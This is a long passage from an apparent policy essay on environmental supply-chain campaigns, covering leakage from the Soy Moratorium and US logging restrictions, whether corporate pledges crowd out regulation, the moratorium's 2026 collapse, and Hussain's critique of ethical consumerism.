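*Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation* (Villoria, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) used a model of world trade and land use to include more distant effects. In the simulation, the moratorium directly prevented 409,000 hectares of clearing in the Amazon from 2011 to 2016. But it caused 215,000 hectares of clearing elsewhere in Brazil, almost half of it in other parts of the Amazon, and about 13,000 hectares abroad. *L* was therefore about 56 percent, and the net reduction in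 clearing was about 180,000 hectares.

Little of the clearing moved abroad because Brazil's main competitor in the Chinese market is the United States, where farmers could grow more soy on existing farmland. Villoria and colleagues warn that the result may differ for other crops such as oil palm, which grows mostly in climates that also support rainforest.

If the same rate applied to the 18,000 square kilometres that the 2020 analysis credits to the moratorium, the net saving would be only about 8,000. That estimate is probably too low, because the model can't account for local rules and property rights, which could stop farmers from clearing forest elsewhere. But the 2020 analysis could have missed price effects that spread across Brazil, so some leakage is likely.

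### Buyers with little to fear from a campaign

Brazilians eat more than 70 percent of the beef their country produces. According to the University of Cambridge, zero-deforestation commitments cover 82 percent of the beef exported from the Brazilian Amazon but leave out much of the beef sold within Brazil. A boycott in London or Berlin can't easily affect those domestic sales. Brazilian prosecutors had more success when they used the threat of lawsuits to persuade the country's retailers to drop slaughterhouses linked to illegal clearing.

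Small companies can also escape notice. Gollnow and colleagues (2022), as summarised by TABLE, found that companies' commitments did not cover more than half of the Brazilian forest suitable for soy. They recommend extending the commitments to more traders, including smaller ones that are less exposed to publicity.

China is the largest importer of soy, so its demand matters more than Europe's. Villoria and colleagues simulated rules for every company that exported Brazilian soy to the European Union, and then for every company that exported it to China:

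| Companies that stop buying soy from newly cleared land | Leakage within Brazil | Net forest saved worldwide, 2011–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Soy Moratorium members only | 53% | 180,000 hectares |
| All companies with existing pledges | 47% | 288,000 hectares |
| Exporters to the EU, plus the moratorium | 43% | 398,000 hectares |
| Exporters to China, plus the moratorium | 43% | 408,000 hectares |
| Exporters to either, plus the moratorium | 43% | 417,000 hectares |

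A European rule does almost as well as a Chinese one in the simulation, but only because Villoria and colleagues assume that an exporter would clean up everything it buys, since keeping clean soy separate would cost more. If exporters did keep it separate, they could send the clean soy to Europe and the rest to China, and the European rule would cause reshuffling, much as in the example with 60 clean loads. The same could happen under the EU Deforestation Regulation, which covers only products on the European market or exported from it.

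Chinese companies aren't necessarily indifferent to campaigns or forests, though. In a scorecard, the campaign group Mighty Earth (2026) rates COFCO, a Chinese state-owned trader, as weak on tracing its indirect suppliers, but notes that COFCO supported the Soy Moratorium during 2025. Mighty Earth also reports a setback in the zero-deforestation commitment of Cargill, an American company.

### Leakage from the American logging restrictions

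The logging restrictions that protected the northern spotted owl also caused leakage. In *Federal timber restrictions, interregional spillovers, and the impact on US softwood markets*, Wear and Murray (2004) used a statistical model of the lumber market to estimate that the reduction in federal timber sales raised lumber prices by roughly 15 percent in the mid-1990s. The higher prices encouraged logging elsewhere.

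Murray, McCarl and Lee (2004) turned those results into leakage rates in *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs*. From 1990 to 1995, federal harvests in the West were lower by an average of about 2.1 billion board feet (the US unit for lumber) a year.

| Where other loggers cut more | Extra timber a year (board feet) | Leakage so far |
|---|---|---|
| Private land in the West | 895 million | 43% |
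| The American South | 300 million | 58% |
| Canada | 550 million | 84% |

Murray and colleagues also give a formula for leakage through prices. If the forests inside and outside a reserve hold the same amount of carbon for each unit of timber, it is

*L* = *e* / [*e* − *E*(1 + *R*)]

Here *e* is the percentage by which other producers increase supply when the price rises by 1 percent, and *E* is the percentage change in the quantity buyers demand, which is normally negative. *R* is the amount of timber the rule removes, as a fraction of the remaining supply. If *e* is 1, *E* is −1 and *R* is 0.1, *L* is 1/2.1, or just under half. For American lumber, *e* was about 0.46 and *E* only −0.06, which puts leakage at about 87 percent. Builders hardly reduced their purchases when lumber became more expensive, so other producers replaced most of the timber the rule removed.

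A smaller restriction also leaks proportionally more under the formula, because *L* rises as *R* falls, so leakage can matter even for a campaign that protects one small forest. Leakage falls if buyers can't easily replace the timber, but even rare timber can be replaceable. Protecting mahogany at one site in Bolivia may send buyers to another site or to Brazil.

The loss of environmental benefit can differ from the 84 percent loss of timber savings. In a separate simulation by Murray and colleagues, protecting old growth on the western side of the Pacific Northwest leaked only 16 percent of the carbon saved, because some logging moved to younger forests that held less carbon. Protecting forests in the south-central United States leaked 68 percent. The simulation covers American regions, so it may miss carbon lost in Canada.

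Higher prices also encouraged landowners to plant trees. In *Federal Timber Restriction Impacts on U.S. Softwood Planting*, Liu, Sohngen and Baker (2021) studied 537 southern counties and concluded that new planting would eventually make up for the carbon leakage. Even if it does, a pine plantation in Georgia can't replace an old-growth forest logged in British Columbia.

### Which rules leak less

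Leakage depends more on what a rule covers than on whether a government or a company made it. A rule leaks less if it covers most buyers and each company's whole supply, including its indirect suppliers. Covering products that compete for the same land also helps, since a soy rule can affect ranching. Where some leakage is unavoidable, campaigners can still protect places that would suffer more damage than the places used instead, as the carbon estimates for old growth suggest.

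Within a country, a well-enforced law also reaches laggards. Rachael Garrett, who worked on both the soy simulation and the later cattle study, argues in the University of Cambridge's *Companies' deforestation-free supply chain pledges have barely impacted forest clearance* that state policies have better potential to cover different crops, land users and regions. But the American restrictions covered only federal land, which left private landowners free to log more. Across borders, a global trader's pledge may cover more than a national law. An import law falls between the two, because it binds every company selling in one market but lets them sell the rest of their goods elsewhere.

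So leakage can in principle affect both company campaigns and regulation, but it can make an early company campaign look more successful than it is. In the soy example with 60 clean loads, reshuffling alone can supply the first 60 percent of the market to commit, so those commitments save nothing, and each further 1 percent saves one load. Campaigners usually start with brand-sensitive firms, so the firms whose commitments would save the most forest may be the hardest to pressure.

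## Whether voluntary commitments reduce demand for law

When nearly every company in an industry joins a pledge, less of the activity the pledge restricts shifts to companies that haven't joined. But in experiments, pledges that a whole industry joins also reduce support for a law the most. If this holds outside experiments, campaigners who persuade an entire industry to accept a modest standard may make a stricter law harder to win.

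It is less clear whether voluntary commitments reduce demand for law in practice. They can make voters, activists and officials less keen on regulation, but some people become more supportive of a law once companies have acted. It is hard to find a law that failed because of a pledge. The best candidate is a proposed German energy tax, but Germany adopted one four years later.

### Why a pledge could work either way

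The simplest reason for crowding out is that people think companies are already dealing with the problem. *Stark choices for corporate reform* (Kovvali, 2023) quotes the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, who make this argument about companies' promises to look after workers, communities and others affected by their business. They call such promises counterproductive because the promises "deflect outside pressures" for government measures.

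Politicians may also see less to gain from a law if companies will get some of the credit. In a Swiss survey, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021, *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*) found that people held parliament somewhat less responsible for a policy's results when companies or other outside groups had helped to design it. Parliament therefore gets less credit if the policy works but also less blame if it fails, which gives cautious politicians a reason to leave the matter to companies.

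Dennis Kolcava, a political scientist at ETH Zurich, puts the case for crowding out into a formula. As Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, explains it, a person's demand for more regulation, *R*, depends on how much the person thinks companies are already doing, *L*:

*R* = *R*(*P*(*L*), *M*(*L*))

A person's demand for regulation rises with *P*, how much good they expect further regulation to do, and falls with *M*, how much they expect further environmental action to cost. If supermarkets seem to have replaced most of their plastic packaging already, demand for a law falls because the law has less left to achieve, which lowers *P*, and because the remaining packaging is probably the hardest to replace, which raises *M*.

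People who expect voluntary commitments to increase demand for law can object to the assumption about *M*. Before any company has acted, most people have little idea what a change would cost, and the industry may say it would be ruinous. If a large grocer then stops selling eggs from caged hens and stays in business, people may lower their estimate of the cost and become more willing to require the same of every grocer. Officials may draw the same conclusion. Dana and Nadler (2019) note in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that regulators sometimes demand more from companies that have shown they can be green, much as activists do in Baron and Diermeier's model. A company's announcement can also alert people to a problem they had never thought about.

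A pledge may also fail to reduce demand for law because people don't believe it. In a Boston University survey, reported in *Falling confidence that American businesses will help stop climate change, survey says*, the share of Americans who thought corporate climate initiatives would make a difference fell from 60 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in 2025. In 2025, 57 percent agreed that corporate climate promises were mostly empty. In Kolcava's formula, *L* hardly changes for these people, so their demand for a law should hardly change either.

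### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz of Stanford ran the best-known experiments on this question, in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They tested three groups that can demand environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. The National Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, helped them reach the activists. The experiments covered six environmental issues, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

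The researchers gave people descriptions of voluntary programmes that differed in how many of an industry's companies had joined and how far those companies went, then asked how much they wanted the government to step in. Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, differences between the answers must come from the descriptions. That is a big advantage over comparing real industries, where companies often make pledges because they face the threat of a law.

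Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. Even a shallow commitment could have this effect, which was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

It makes sense that participation matters so much, because people can easily see the need for a law when a third of an industry stays out. Once every company joins, the argument about laggards disappears, even if the companies have promised very little. Kolcava points out that a shallow promise by the whole industry is therefore the cheapest way for companies to avoid regulation, since it protects all of them and puts none at a disadvantage. Such an arrangement is hard to hold together, because each company would rather enjoy the protection while the others pay for it.

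Campaigners should worry more about the results for activists and officials than about the results for voters, because activists decide which campaigns to run and officials decide which rules to draft. Most voters never write to a legislator about packaging.

In two studies, Dana and Nadler of Northwestern University found instead that companies could increase support for legislation by announcing that they had adopted politically contested practices such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs, though the effect depended on people's political orientation.

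The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to, because the studies asked about different kinds of law. Malhotra and colleagues asked about regulation much stricter than what the companies were doing. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make the companies' new practice compulsory. A supermarket that trims its packaging may make a total ban on plastic seem excessive, while one that has gone cage-free makes a cage-free law seem feasible. If this is right, a pledge helps campaigners who want to extend it to every company and hurts those who want a law that goes much further. The studies differ in other ways too, so this is only a possible explanation.

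### Swiss voters and a real referendum

Switzerland is a good place to study the question because its citizens vote directly on laws. The Responsible Business Initiative was a proposal to hold Swiss companies to human rights and environmental standards abroad. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020) reports a survey of 1,564 people about the proposal, conducted ahead of a national vote on it. About 60 percent initially supported state intervention. Support fell when people learned of companies' voluntary efforts, but it fell substantially only when those efforts were credible.

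This may still be consistent with the American finding that modest programmes are enough to reduce demand for law, because a programme can be modest and still credible, for instance if every company has joined and someone checks the results. If people's support for a law falls only when a pledge looks sound, campaigners also have less reason to worry, since those people may be right that the law has become less necessary.

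A later experiment tested whether critics can undo the effect. In late 2019 Kolcava surveyed 2,112 Swiss citizens about either plastic packaging or imported cars. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure, and a second read about what companies were doing voluntarily. For packaging, this included retailers' promise to cut at least 12,000 tonnes of plastic by the end of 2020, almost 5 percent of the plastic waste from Swiss households. A third group read the same claims followed by a magazine-style article accusing the companies of greenwashing. The packaging version of the article argued that replacing plastic with paper made no ecological sense.

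People who read the accusation clearly thought less of the companies' voluntary measures, rating them 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than the group that read the neutral text did. But they were no more likely than that group to want a law. They were 0.16 points more in favour of making companies report their progress than people who had read only the companies' claims, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Kolcava detected no difference in support for a law to cut the use of disposable products or of petrol and diesel cars.

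One explanation is that support for plastic rules was already high and had little room to rise. Another is that people on the left and right reacted differently. Left-leaning respondents became less supportive of regulation after reading about the companies' efforts, and the greenwashing article did not raise their support above its starting level. Right-leaning respondents became more supportive, but the change was statistically significant only after they had also read the greenwashing article. Kolcava suggests that they may see a law as a minimum standard that should follow what companies already do.

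These comparisons between left and right are weaker evidence than the main experiment, because researchers can't randomly assign political ideology. If the pattern is real, though, the average effect on voters is the wrong measure. Where a law needs conservative votes, a pledge could help more by winning over a few sceptics than it hurts by reducing environmentalists' enthusiasm.

In the actual vote on November 29, 2020, the initiative won 50.7 percent of the votes but a majority in only 8 of the 26 cantons, according to *Vote on Responsible Business Initiative* (2020) by economiesuisse, the Swiss business federation. It failed because it needed a majority of both. A milder law that the government and parliament had prepared as a counter-proposal took effect instead. Economiesuisse had opposed the initiative and welcomed the outcome.

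Support in the vote was about nine points lower than the survey's starting figure. Voluntary programmes might explain some of that gap, but so might the business campaign against the initiative, the counter-proposal, or the difference between answering a survey and casting a vote. Demand for a law continued after the defeat. By September 2025 the Swiss were debating another Responsible Business Initiative and another counter-proposal, and economiesuisse's *No special regulation for sustainability* (2025) objected that the new initiative ignored existing standards and that voters had already rejected the idea.

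### Inspections, chemical plants and an energy tax

Voluntary programmes can also weaken the enforcement of existing laws. In the early 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Resources' *A voluntary approach to environmental regulation* reports that participants still had to obey every environmental law and that the EPA said it would not go easier on them.

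Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, nonetheless found evidence that regulators scrutinised companies less after they joined, and that companies joined partly because they expected this. The lighter scrutiny may not have harmed the public, since Innes and Sam also found that the programme reduced pollution, and an agency with too few inspectors may do well to send them to companies that have promised nothing. But a company could join, receive less scrutiny and then do little, because the EPA had no legal means of enforcing commitments made under the programme.

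The chemical industry adopted Responsible Care partly to head off stricter laws after the Bhopal disaster, but the programme is a less convincing example of crowding out than that motive suggests, because Congress still legislated. Canada's chemical association started the programme in 1985 and the American one followed in 1988. Congress passed a law in 1986 that made companies disclose their toxic releases and help communities prepare for chemical emergencies, and in 1990 it required plants that handle dangerous substances to plan for accidents. The programme may still have made the 1990 law milder.

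The German case looks more like a trade. In March 1995, just before a United Nations climate conference in Berlin, German industry associations promised to cut their carbon dioxide emissions or energy use per unit of output by up to 20 percent by 2005. The federal government then shelved plans for an energy tax and a regulation on industrial waste heat. The promise was weaker than it sounded because it did not limit total emissions. A steelmaker that emits 20 percent less per ton but produces 25 percent more steel emits as much as before.

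This could have happened without any change in public demand for a tax. German companies often offered voluntary agreements when they saw legislation coming, and here the government accepted the offer. This is closer to Egorov and Harstad's model, in which a regulator holds off because a pledge is cheaper, than to the survey experiments. In 1999 a new government of Social Democrats and Greens introduced a tax after all, with reduced rates for manufacturers. The pledge may have gained industry four years without the tax and perhaps some of that discount, although the change of government probably had more to do with the timing.

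Public policy also seems to produce some pledges, so it can be misleading to assume that pledges come first and affect policy afterwards. Research by Aldy, an economist at Harvard Kennedy School, shows that companies' carbon targets often mirror goals that governments have already set. Some companies even base the carbon price they use in internal planning on existing carbon taxes and emissions trading schemes.

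### From survey answers to laws

Participants in experiments are told about a pledge, but in ordinary life people often don't know about it. Caputo et al. (2023) surveyed American egg buyers and found that 56 percent didn't know whether their grocery store had promised to go cage-free, and only 19 percent believed it had. A pledge can't reassure voters who have never heard of it, so the experiments probably overstate the effect on the general public. They are less likely to overstate it for activists and officials, who follow these announcements as part of their work.

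A California vote on cage-free eggs also provides a rough test. Hundreds of companies around the world have promised over the past decade or so to buy only cage-free eggs, often after pressure campaigns (Mendez and Peacock, 2023). Many American companies had made this promise by November 2018, when about 63 percent of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which requires eggs sold in the state to come from cage-free hens. More people might have voted for it without the pledges, but a majority clearly didn't think the pledges had made a law unnecessary. The law also required what many companies had already promised, and Dana and Nadler's results suggest that a pledge can help that kind of law.

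Another weakness of the experiments is that they measure opinion minutes after people read a short text. A campaign for a law lasts years, and in that time companies miss deadlines, journalists investigate and scandals occur. Majority support also doesn't guarantee a law, as the Swiss vote showed. Small changes in opinion probably matter most when a law is close to passing.

Even if pledges do make laws less likely, a campaign group may still be right to accept one. Suppose that the chance of getting a law is *p* without the pledge and *p′* with it, and that the pledge achieves a fraction *v* of what the law would. If the law would replace the pledge, accepting the pledge does more good on average when

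*v* > (*p* − *p′*) / (1 − *p′*)

In the invented figures below, the pledge always halves the chance of a law:

| Chance of a law without the pledge | Chance with the pledge | Share of the law's benefit the pledge must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | More than 5% |
| 40% | 20% | More than 25% |
| 80% | 40% | More than 67% |

Even a weak pledge is worth having if a law is unlikely anyway, but if a law is likely, the pledge has to be nearly as good as the law. This calculation ignores how long the law would take to pass, which would favour the pledge, and how long the pledge and the law would each last. There is no trade-off if the pledge makes a law more likely, as it might when the law would only extend the pledge to everyone.

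Campaigners may also be able to reduce the risk through the terms they negotiate. In the 2021 study, Kolcava and colleagues asked 1,941 Swiss citizens to choose five times between two policies that combined voluntary action by companies with some government involvement. The policies concerned either pesticides or the financial sector's carbon emissions. People preferred policies with strong monitoring and public reporting, and policies under which new legislation would follow if the voluntary measures failed. Including that last condition in a pledge keeps legislation on the agenda, although a later government would still have to introduce it.

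## How long private commitments and laws last

Whether campaigners should accept a pledge in place of a law also depends on how long each would last. The Soy Moratorium lasted almost twenty years, longer than Brazil's government kept up its own crackdown on forest clearing. Traders abandoned the moratorium when state governments made it expensive to keep, not because protesters lost interest, which is a common worry about pledges. But a new president later revived the crackdown, while the moratorium shows little sign of returning.

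### How the Soy Moratorium ended

The traders refused to buy soy from newly cleared land, even if the clearing was legal. Many growers objected to a private rule stricter than the law, and legislators in Mato Grosso, one of the main soy states, sided with the growers.

The state passed its law in October 2024. The Assembleia Legislativa de Mato Grosso's *Lei nº 12.709, de 24 de outubro de 2024* (2024) denies state tax breaks and public land to any company that belongs to an agreement restricting farming on land that environmental law leaves unprotected. A company that breaks this rule immediately loses its tax breaks and has to repay what it received that year. The traders could still keep the moratorium, but they would lose these benefits.

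Flávio Dino, a Supreme Court justice, suspended the law in December 2024, a few days before it was due to take effect. In April 2025 he allowed its main restriction to take effect, but only from January 1, 2026, to give the two sides time to talk. He reasoned that a state need not grant new tax breaks to companies that demand more than the law requires (quoted by another justice in STF's *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*, 2025).

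Meanwhile Cade, Brazil's antitrust authority, was investigating whether the traders had formed a cartel. In August 2025 it ordered them to suspend the moratorium, but then relented. In November Dino halted every court and administrative case about the moratorium, including Cade's, until the full Supreme Court could rule.

So when the tax rule took effect in January 2026, no authority was forbidding the moratorium. The traders' association, Abiove, and the participating companies withdrew that month anyway, according to Bouças (2026), in *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation*. Repórter Brasil (2026) explains that ADM, Bunge and Cargill left because they feared losing billions of reais in state tax breaks. Greenpeace had targeted the same three companies in 2006, but the states' pressure to leave the moratorium was stronger than the campaigners' pressure to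 join one.

On August 12, 2026 the Supreme Court upheld both the moratorium and the restrictions that had brought it down. *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições* (Macia, 2026) summarises Dino's winning argument that companies are free to choose whose soy they buy and states are free to choose which companies they subsidise. Edson Fachin, the court's president, would have struck down the restrictions because he thought governments shouldn't use taxes to punish companies for protecting the environment more than the law requires. Three other justices wanted to let Cade decide whether the moratorium was legal.

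The court also ordered an end to the cases against the moratorium, including the one at Cade, according to Folhapress' *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça* (2026). That should end a suit in Mato Grosso seeking more than R$1 billion for farmers' alleged losses.

The traders now face much less risk from the courts, but they would still lose their tax breaks if they rejoined the moratorium. The ruling covered laws in Mato Grosso and Rondônia. By July, Tocantins and Maranhão had passed similar laws, and Pará and Goiás were considering them. Abiove welcomed the ruling but referred to the moratorium in the past tense (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*). Mato Grosso's soy growers promised to fight any agreement that restored the moratorium's restrictions.

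### What its end could do to the forest

In July 2026 the journal *Science* published a projection that ending the moratorium could add 1.4 million hectares of Amazon clearing by 2035, equal to about 17 percent of the area cleared in the past decade. Spread evenly, that is roughly 1,500 square kilometres a year, nearly half the area cleared in the year to July 2026.

Bouças reports that the researchers came from three American universities, Greenpeace and WWF-Brazil, so some of them work for groups with an interest in the moratorium. They identified 9.1 million hectares of private forest that owners could legally clear and that is highly suitable for soy. Speculators could target another 28.7 million hectares of public forest. Existing soy farms have only 60,000 hectares left that they could legally clear for the crop. The projection therefore depends mostly on what speculators and new soy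 farmers do, which is harder to predict than what established growers do.

The researchers also compared the prices farmers received in municipalities under the moratorium with prices elsewhere, and found no systematic difference. Tiago Reis of WWF-Brazil, one of the researchers, said this disproved the cartel accusation. That claim is too strong, because collusion could lower prices in both kinds of municipality if the same traders buy in both. An average price also doesn't show what happened to a farmer whose soy the traders refused. But the finding makes it less likely that the moratorium cost most farmers much money.

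Aprosoja Brasil, the soy growers' association, replied that deforestation alerts had fallen by 37.5 percent between August 2025 and May 2026, while the moratorium was breaking down. It also objected that the projection included illegal clearing, even though Brazil had not loosened its environmental laws.

Clearing in the Amazon did fall. Alerts for the year to July were down by about 37 percent, to 2,874 square kilometres, according to Brandão (2026), in *Desmatamento na Amazônia cai 36,87% no último ano*. INPE's separate annual survey found a larger drop, 41.8 percent. NovoEste's 2026 article of the same title reports that alerts fell by 49 percent in Mato Grosso, so the state that did most to end the moratorium had a larger fall than the region as a whole.

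This is some evidence against an immediate rush to clear land for soy, but it can't show that the moratorium had stopped mattering. Half of the ten months Aprosoja chose came before the traders withdrew, and most of the rest fell in the rainy season, when people clear less forest. Someone who clears forest for soy may also need a year or more to prepare the land, and until August nobody knew how the Supreme Court would rule.

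The alerts also cover clearing for every purpose, and the federal government was enforcing against all of it. If enforcement cut clearing by 2,000 square kilometres and the end of the moratorium added 300, the total would still fall by 1,700.

In the Cerrado, the savanna where the moratorium never applied, clearing fell by 23.8 percent in the year to July 2026, according to INPE's *Brasil alcança menores taxas de desmatamento da série histórica na Amazônia* (2026). The Amazon improved more than the Cerrado even as it lost the moratorium, which gives the growers' position some weak support. But most of the clearing in the Cerrado is on private land, unlike in the Amazon, so a federal crackdown may affect the two regions differently. A better test would repeat the triple-differences study of the moratorium with several years of data from after January 2026.

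### How enforcement lapsed and returned

Aprosoja's point about unchanged laws is less reassuring because Brazil has not always enforced them. Clearing rose again in 2013, while the federal action plan was still officially in place. Under President Jair Bolsonaro, from 2019 to 2022, the government shelved the plan and stopped imposing sanctions for illegal clearing that satellites had detected.

People cleared more than 45,000 square kilometres during those four years (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil says Amazon deforestation fell to the lowest level since 1988*). That averages over 11,000 a year, more than twice the 2012 figure. The Forest Code's limits on clearing and the Soy Moratorium both still applied, but the moratorium evidently couldn't make up for the missing enforcement, partly because it didn't cover clearing for cattle.

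President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva revived the plan soon after taking office in January 2023. He brought back officials who had designed it two decades earlier, and his government restored the sanctions. In the year to July 2026, people cleared 3,335 square kilometres, the smallest area since records began in 1988 and 71 percent less than in 2022 (The Brazilian Report, *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon hits a record low*, 2026). The figure is preliminary and excludes the fires reported since September (EconoTimes, *Brazil Estimates Amazon Deforestation Fell 41.8% to a Record Low*, 2026).

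Clearing surged when the government stopped enforcing the law and fell after enforcement resumed. Prices and other conditions also changed, so enforcement may not explain all of the rise and fall. But the pattern fits the earlier evidence from cloud cover that inspections reduce clearing.

### What ends each kind of rule

| | Soy Moratorium | Federal crackdown |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 2006 | 2004 |
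| Who ended it | The traders, after states threatened their tax breaks | The Bolsonaro government |
| How fast | 15 months after Mato Grosso passed its law | Within one presidential term |
| What remained | State satellite maps and land registry; a ruling that the moratorium was constitutional | The Forest Code, the satellites, the inspection agency and experienced officials |
| Revival | None so far | 2023 |

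Both rules were fragile because the people who wanted to end them needed little consent from others. Each trader could leave the moratorium, and a president could stop enforcement without a repeal by Congress.

Some laws are much harder to undo. Amending the Northwest Forest Plan will take the US Forest Service more than four years even if it keeps to its schedule, and environmental groups can sue if the agency ignores the existing plan in the meantime. Brazil's Forest Code also outlasted Bolsonaro's presidency, but it did little to protect the forest without inspectors to enforce it.

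A pledge can also fade without anyone ending it, as Home Depot's promise about "endangered" forests did. A company that lets a pledge fade avoids the bad publicity of openly quitting, so the moratorium's clear end date is probably unusual.

What remains afterwards can matter more than how often a rule fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies have a 5 percent chance each year of abandoning a pledge and never return to it. Suppose also that a government has a 10 percent chance each year of ceasing to enforce a law, and a 25 percent chance each year of resuming once it has stopped. Write *h* for the yearly chance that the pledge ends, *a* for the chance that enforcement stops and *b* for the chance that it resumes. After *t* years, the chances that each rule is working are

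pledge = (1 − *h*)^*t*

law = *b*/(*a* + *b*) + [*a*/(*a* + *b*)](1 − *a* − *b*)^*t*

| Years after the start | Pledge still in force | Government enforcing the law |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 75% |
| 10 | 60% | 72% |
| 20 | 36% | 71% |

The law is twice as likely as a company's pledge to fail in any given year that it is working, but from about the sixth year it is more likely to be in force because it can be restored after it fails. This advantage shrinks if campaigners can persuade companies to renew a pledge. It also shrinks if a government dismantles its inspection agency or drives out the staff, because the next government then has less to restart.

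The calculation overstates the law's benefit in one respect. An old forest cleared during a four-year lapse in enforcement doesn't grow back when enforcement resumes, so a government that enforces a law 71 percent of the time may save much less than 71 percent of the forest. Landowners who expect another lapse can also wait until then to clear their land. Steady enforcement matters more when a law protects forests than when it limits a pollutant that disappears soon after factories stop releasing it.

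A private rule may last longer if a law somewhere requires the same thing. Mato Grosso's law exempts companies that set stricter terms to comply with the law of the country where they will sell the product. A trader can therefore lose its tax breaks for refusing soy from newly cleared land under a voluntary agreement, but keep them if it refuses the same soy to comply with the EU Deforestation Regulation. Once the twice-delayed EU rules apply, the exemption could preserve some of the moratorium's effect, but only for soy bound for Europe.

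## The democratic legitimacy of rules agreed between campaigners and companies

Aprosoja Brasil, the Brazilian soy growers' association, called the Soy Moratorium "a private restriction with no legal basis and no compensation" in a July 2026 statement to Bouças. This complaint does not depend on how much forest the moratorium saved. People could make similar complaints about most private governance, because unelected campaigners and companies make rules for loggers, farmers and fishers who often have no say in them.

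People may have reason to accept a rule because a fair procedure produced it or because it has good results. Political scientists call these input and output legitimacy, and a rule can have one without the other. If a rich person bribes officials to spend more on health care for the poor, the spending may do a lot of good, but the bribery is still objectionable. A legislature can also follow a fair procedure and vote to let loggers clear a forest that will never grow back.

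The evidence that the FSC slowed forest clearing in Chile would largely settle the question of its legitimacy there if good results were enough, but critics of private rules think legitimacy requires more than good results.

### Hussain's argument

The bribery example comes from the philosopher Waheed Hussain, who argued in *Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?* (2012) that many consumer campaigns are undemocratic. The argument concerns people who buy or boycott to give companies an economic reason to change, as Fink and Schubert explain in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*. Hussain did not object to people who avoid a product only because they don't want to take part in wrongdoing themselves.

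Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?*, a notice for a talk, shows why democratic legitimacy is a problem even for people who support the forest campaigns. If consumers may press companies to cut carbon emissions, may they also press pharmacies to stop selling the morning-after pill? Anyone who accepts the first but not the second needs a better reason than preferring one cause to the other.

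Hussain's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a liberal democracy, it matters how a society changes as well as whether the change is good.
2. The market is a social institution that gives people power over each other, and the state's laws back that power. Society can therefore limit what people use it for, just as it lets citizens vote but forbids them to sell their votes.
3. People disagree about social goals, and they should be able to take part as equals in deciding between them.
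4. Market power is very unequal. Using it to impose a contested goal lets richer and better organised people bypass that decision.
5. People may therefore use market power to change society only as a step towards a democratic decision.

Hussain also worried that boycotts could take away people's basic liberties and bring political conflict into everyday dealings. Hassoun, in *Consumption and Social Change*, lists the six conditions that Hussain thought a campaign had to meet:

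- It deprives nobody of their basic liberties.
- It aims to make significant progress on an agenda based on a reasonable idea of the common good.
- The formal democratic process has not already addressed the issue.
- The process that guides the campaign is suitably representative and deliberative.
- That process produces standards and arguments that could be the basis of a law.
- The campaign as a whole tries to raise awareness and, if necessary, to get the issue onto the legislative agenda.

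These conditions come close to requiring campaigners to use pressure on companies as a way to get laws passed. Lyon and Salant recommend that strategy because it might work, whereas Hussain thought it was the only proper use of the pressure.

Hussain added that people who press for change in another country must respect that country's democratic process. On Hassoun's reading, British shoppers could insist that factories in the Philippines meet Philippine or international labour standards, but could not refuse their goods for falling short of British ones. The Home Depot campaign would probably fail this test, since American protesters were trying to stop logging that British Columbia's elected government allowed. Hussain made exceptions for very serious injustices such as apartheid, but not for the ordinary failings of rich democracies.

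### Replies to Hussain

The most obvious defence of boycotts is that boycotters are only exercising an ordinary liberty, which Lechterman, Jenkins and Strawser call the commonsense view in *#StopHateForProfit and the Ethics of Boycotting by Corporations*. No company has a right to anyone's custom, so a customer who shops elsewhere does it no wrong. This argument is convincing for one shopper, or even a million, but less so when a few companies buy nearly everything an industry produces, because a supplier they turn away has almost no one else to sell to.

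The best-known defence of boycotts against Hussain's criticism is *Ethical Consumerism*, by Christian Barry and Kate MacDonald (2018). According to Matsuo's Japanese review of the debate, *倫理的消費はリベラル・デモクラシーの脅威か?* (2023), they reject the comparison between boycotts and bribery. Bribery corrupts a public decision, but a boycott that asks a company to do more than the law requires leaves the law unchanged, just as paying workers more than the minimum wage does.

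They also doubt that there is ever a clear moment when the law has "addressed" an issue. Hassoun points out that governments have considered forestry many times without ending the debate, and that the George W. Bush administration loosened the Northwest Forest Plan's survey requirements after the plan had supposedly settled the matter. Old trees can be lost while legislators continue to debate.

Another reply is that nobody voted for companies' existing practices either. Home Depot's managers, not the voters of British Columbia, decided to stock old-growth cedar. The province allowed the logging but did not require anyone to buy the wood. If protesters had to wait for a democratic decision before pressing the company, the managers' decision would stand in the meantime.

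Hussain answered that people who shop for price and quality don't have to meet the six conditions, because markets can then make many of them better off without making anyone worse off. Fink and Schubert think this is inconsistent, because Hussain accepted that ordinary shopping also changes society enormously, creating new kinds of work and even new cities. A logger loses the same amount whether a builder switches from cedar to pine to save money or to save old trees, yet only the builder who wants to save trees has to deliberate with fellow citizens first.

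This objection seems right, and it suggests that how much power people have over others matters more than why they use it. By that standard, companies need at least as much scrutiny as boycotters. MacDonald and Barry argue that companies already use lobbying, donations and advertising to influence political debate in their favour, so a boycott can make politics more equal.

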